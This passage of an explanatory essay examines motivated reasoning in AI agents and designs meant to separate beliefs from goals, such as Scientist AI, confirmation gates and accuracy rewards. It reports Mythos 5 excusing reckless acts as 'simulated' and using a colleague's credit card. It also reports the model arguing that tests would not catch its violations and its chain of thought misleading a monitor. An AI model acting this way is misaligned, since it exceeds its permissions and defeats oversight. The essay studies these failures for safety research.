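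Opus 4.6 was among the highest scorers on this scale, above Mythos 5, but it did severe harm in only 21 per cent of runs of the capture-the-flag scenario. A model can therefore reason with more bias than Mythos 5 and still do much less harm, which is another reason to treat the misreading and the recklessness as separate faults.

The training records contained milder examples. A classifier flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. The rate in Mythos 5 fell from 3.4 per cent early in training to 2.0 per cent late in training. The most common argument was that the tests would not check for the violation. "This isn't real" made up only 0.5 per cent of the flagged episodes. In some computer tasks, though, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website was simulated. It did so more often than most other recent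 models, typically where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

During training, the model's belief that it was in a simulation was true. A model that has learned almost entirely in simulations has good reason to expect another one, and carrying that expectation onto the real internet would be an honest mistake. But it should not have learned that such behaviour is acceptable in a simulation.

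Anthropic infers that its training did not directly encourage biased reasoning, because the rates fell or stayed flat. That is plausible, but the rates don't prove it. Reward could have slowed the habit's decline, and a classifier that detects mild excuses may not measure what went wrong in Mythos 5. Howe and Carroll saw the habit grow under reward, though in a small model whose rewards were wholly opposed to its later rules. Anthropic found no single root cause for the incidents.

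Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces the problem. Some of its "alignment environments" take an ordinary task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the environments out was a mistake.

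The researchers later took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training, which averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning, and continued training it with a wider set of alignment environments. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released.

This is, or nearly is, a rare comparison between agents with different training histories. It suggests that what a model is rewarded for affects how it treats inconvenient evidence. But the score measures the written argument, so the extra training may have taught the model to write more candidly, or to recognise impossible tasks, without making its beliefs more accurate. Anthropic could test this by giving both versions the original prompt, with the certificates and server replies from the original incident, and asking each for the probability that the internet is real.

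## Whether a capable AI's beliefs can be kept apart from its wants

Anthropic's alignment environments are meant to improve the reasoning of a network that also earns rewards for finishing tasks. A more thorough remedy would be to train one system only to predict accurately and give the goals to another. Small agents such as Dreamer already come close to this, because their world models learn from prediction errors. It is less clear whether a system built this way could do original research or run a company's computers as well as today's models do.

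### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to keep beliefs apart from wants. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Given the world model, each question has one correct probability, so an ideal system could not choose an answer for the effects it would have. The researchers plan to fine-tune an existing model in the short term to estimate the risks of other AIs' actions, and eventually to train a predictor from scratch so that it doesn't pick up human drives by imitating human text.

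Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version. The predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the output of computer code and mathematical proofs count as facts, while nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said. If a server is labelled "test copy", the predictor learns only that someone gave it that label. It remains uncertain whether the server really is a copy, and allows for other explanations, such as an engineer forgetting to rename the server when it went live.

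The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, as well as subtler feedback such as saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the system, illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game, making his forecast accurate. Scientist AI learns from data collected beforehand, so training never rewards it for making a forecast come true.

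The predictor still has to forecast the consequences of actions. One way to train this safely is to split the training error J into two parts:

J = J_past(beliefs about the past) + J_future(forecasts, with beliefs about the past held fixed)

An error in forecasting what follows a wipe can then change the forecast but not the estimate of whether the database is live. This keeps the estimate separate from predicted consequences during training, as fixed dynamics do during planning. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this approach satisfies their full definition of consequence-invariance.

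Any goals belong to a separate program, the "scaffold", which people can inspect. Before the scaffold acts, it asks the predictor how likely harm is if it goes ahead and if it does nothing. It blocks the action if

ln odds(harm | act) − ln odds(harm | wait) ≥ α

where α is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose customers have a 1 per cent chance of losing their data even if nobody wipes anything, and the limit allows the odds of harm to rise less than tenfold. If the predictor puts p, the probability that the database is live, at 0.6, wiping it multiplies the odds by about 150, and the scaffold blocks it. If the predictor shared the agent's distorted estimate of 0.05, the odds would rise only about fivefold and the wipe would go ahead.

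### What separation leaves open

This design removes some of the ways wants can influence beliefs. The predictor never receives rewards for finished tasks, and it has no goal that tampering with its beliefs would serve. It should also learn that people argue for what they want without learning to do the same.

Selective attention is harder to rule out. Scientist AI has a second component, a generator, that proposes hypotheses and arguments for the predictor to assess. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that the generator can sometimes produce self-serving arguments without doing harm, as long as the predictor judges them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can learn a lot from a powerful, untrusted prover.

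The comparison is less reassuring for evidence than for proofs, because a good argument usually doesn't settle a question the way a valid proof does. The student who recalled four outgoing memories and two shy ones weighed each correctly and still misjudged herself. A neutral predictor would make the same mistake if it treated the generator's arguments as a fair sample, but it can avoid this if it knows how the generator selects them. For example, if an agent could find three reassuring records about any database, the fact that it found three about a particular one is no evidence about that database. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor model how its data is selected. They also want any component that chooses searches or tools to learn from improvements in accuracy, not from outcomes in the world.

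Separating beliefs from wants doesn't prevent model exploitation either. An agent that submits 1,000 plans to a neutral predictor will still find the ones that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Penalizing plans with uncertain predictions helps only if the predictor is uncertain about the plans it misjudges.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a more deliberate version of this conflict. They imagine an agent with one subsystem that wants accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may decide to fool the first. They admit that real subsystems are seldom separate agents with their own goals, but they conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its parts staying equally powerful. Scientist AI does depend on this when it guards another AI, because the 2025 proposal requires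 the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. A developer who improves the agent must therefore improve the guardrail too.

An agent can also reduce the effect of its predictor's errors by searching less hard for highly rated plans. *Quantilization*, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, starts from a trusted range of ordinary plans and picks at random from the fraction f that the predictor rates highest. If the predictor overrates plans in that range by an average of c, it will overrate the chosen plan by at most c/f on average. With c = 1, the expected overestimate is at most 10 when choosing from the best tenth and at most 100 when choosing from the best hundredth. However, someone has to supply the trusted range and know c.

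### Could training produce a dangerous predictor anyway?

Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that would let serious harm through:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group predictors by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

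Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A single false belief can cause thousands of mistakes. Mythos 5's belief that the internet was simulated made all of its nearly 1,900 actions look harmless, without a separate error for each. A predictor with that belief would underestimate harm everywhere. Nothing in consequence-invariant training would favour such a belief, but R might be much larger than their illustration suggests. They accept that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice.

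The limit also doesn't cover honest errors. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so if the data include only logs that never record damage, a predictor that approves every wipe could still count as safe.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources it needed to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the project, according to LawZero (2026). Nobody can measure how much the separation reduces the system's ability until LawZero has trained a large version.

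### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes expects that keeping an AI's beliefs apart from its wants would make it much less capable. In his view, if an AI can apply the full force of its intelligence and motivation to improving its own thinking and choosing what to learn from, its wants will influence where it looks and what it thinks about, so it will be open to motivated reasoning for the same reasons people are. If it can't, he has "a hard time believing" that it will ever do innovative science at a human level or beyond. He gives GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that chooses its behaviour by searching through programs, as examples of AIs that can't direct their own thinking and learning in this way.

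AI systems have done a lot of research since GPT-4. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* credits OpenAI with solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics and publishing solutions to more than 300 open questions in one day. It also reports Anthropic's claim that it used Claude to discover a potential successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, carries out a whole project from idea to paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) notes that one of the system's papers passed peer review, though at a conference workshop.

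These results don't refute Byrnes, because today's systems are not clearly the kind he expected to fail. A model that writes a long chain of thought, decides what to look up and drops unpromising approaches directs much of its own thinking, but it usually doesn't choose what its network is trained on, so it falls between his two cases. Mythos 5 also reasoned with the kind of bias he would predict.

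Systems that direct themselves less make a better test. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize, but people chose the questions it worked on. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These programs can try poor ideas because checking each one takes almost no effort. Fornasiere and colleagues hope for the same arrangement, in which the generator's preferences can't influence whether a candidate passes the check.

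In biology, choosing the right experiment matters much more because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik writes that some AI findings have held up in the laboratory, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funder ARIA, similarly describes only the "early shoots" of AI systems that run this cycle in automated laboratories.

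Byrnes therefore seems to be wrong about fields where ideas can be checked easily and reliably, though he may be right about other fields. Fornasiere and colleagues accept part of the limitation he predicts. Scientist AI runs no experiments and seeks no new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. A person or another AI has to decide what to investigate next, and their wants can influence that decision.

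### Would a smart agent correct itself?

Byrnes thinks the bias need not matter much. He suggests, half-jokingly, that we send future AIs to classes on clear thinking. He argues that a smart enough AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful, and would either seek out such classes or work out the lessons itself. It would end up with many habits that correct for its distortions.

Accurate beliefs are useful to an agent only if it cares about what they would help it avoid. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of p = 0.6 that the database is live, finishing the task is worth 10, and the agent can check the database without penalty. If the agent treats wiping a live database as a loss of 100, checking is worth 4 to it. If the loss is 15, checking is worth 3. If the loss is 10 or less, checking is worth nothing, because the agent would wipe the database whatever it learned. A more intelligent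 agent that cared this little about the database would still have no reason to check, and would be better at working that out.

An agent that cares about the customers has a reason to correct itself, but it has to hear about their losses to do so. People learn to be careful about umbrellas because they get wet when they aren't. If all the complaints go to another department, the database agent never learns which of its habits do damage.

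The 2026 incidents offer a little evidence about such habits. Anthropic's internal research model conceded its bias only when a questioner suggested it. Even if the concession was sincere, the model could recognise the bias without having the habit of looking for it.

### Confirmation before irreversible acts

Another approach is to make the action safe even if the belief is wrong. Suppose the agent may not wipe a database until an engineer confirms that it is a copy. Asking reduces the payoff by 1, and the engineer is always right. If the true probability that the database is live is 0.6, the agent can wipe it 40 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = +3. Wiping without confirmation would average −50. The average with confirmation is still +3 if the agent believes that p is 0.05 or zero.

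Requiring confirmation works only if the agent can't decide for itself when to ask. Asking lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but saves it 90 if the database is live, so by its own estimate asking is worth 90p − 1, where p is the probability it assigns to the database being live. It would ask voluntarily at p = 0.05 but not at p = 0.005, so the most self-deceived agents would skip confirmation. The database software should therefore refuse the command until the engineer approves it.

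The same applies to deciding which actions need approval. A rule to ask before attacking real systems would not have stopped Mythos 5 while it believed its target was simulated. Software that required approval for any connection outside a fixed list of addresses would not have depended on that belief.

The engineer can also be wrong. If the engineer mistakenly approves a fraction e of the live databases, the average result is 3 − 54e, which is positive when e is below about 5.6 per cent. But an engineer who relies on the agent's summary might approve half of them, and the average would fall to −24. Mythos 5's chain of thought misled Anthropic's automated monitor in a similar way. The engineer should look at the customer orders instead of relying on the summary.

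A predictor like Scientist AI's could do some of the checking. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends supplementing the predictor's assessment with other controls that are at least partly independent. A second checker adds little if it shares the first one's false belief.

Approving actions one at a time can still let harm build up. Ten steps that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5 together multiply them by about 58. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget. They also point out that their rule assumes waiting is the cautious choice. But waiting for an engineer also does harm if a database is leaking medical records.

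Sometimes it is simpler to make the act reversible. If the agent's "wipe" command only moves the database into storage for a month, a customer who complains the next day can have it back.

### Rewarding accurate reasoning

Developers could also keep one network and reward it for accuracy as well as for finished tasks. The agent states a probability q that the database is live, and when the truth comes out, training subtracts

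w × (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the database was live and 0 if it was a copy, and w sets the size of the penalty. On average the agent does best by stating the probability p that the evidence supports. Stating any other q costs it an extra w × (q − p)².

Suppose training also gives 10 points for every wipe, with no penalty for damage, and allows a wipe only if q is at most 0.1. When p is 0.6, reporting 0.1 lowers the expected accuracy reward by 0.25w, so an honest report earns more only if w is above 40. When p is 0.2, reporting 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01w, so w has to be above 1,000. The accuracy reward must therefore be very large compared with the task reward to prevent moderate distortions, even though wiping at p = 0.2 loses 10 on average. A separate predictor avoids this problem because it gets no reward for finished tasks.

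This method also needs a record of the truth that the agent can't influence. Demski and Garrabrant describe a "decoupled" form of reinforcement learning, in which feedback about one situation comes from a different one, so a corrupted situation can't corrupt the feedback about itself. In the database example, the developers could take x from customers' complaints rather than the agent's own log.

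If the truth never comes out, developers can only reward reasoning that looks careful to a judge, which may teach the model to look careful without being careful. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general difficulty as getting a subsystem to do its task rather than persuade the rest of the system that it is doing it. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, one motivated argument fooled the AI judge, so training against that judge would have rewarded the argument. Anthropic's extra training lowered its models' bias scores, but those scores also came from written reasoning.

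Developers could test whether training corrected the model's belief by asking it which databases an engineer should back up. If it still left the live database off the list, the training would have improved only its arguments.
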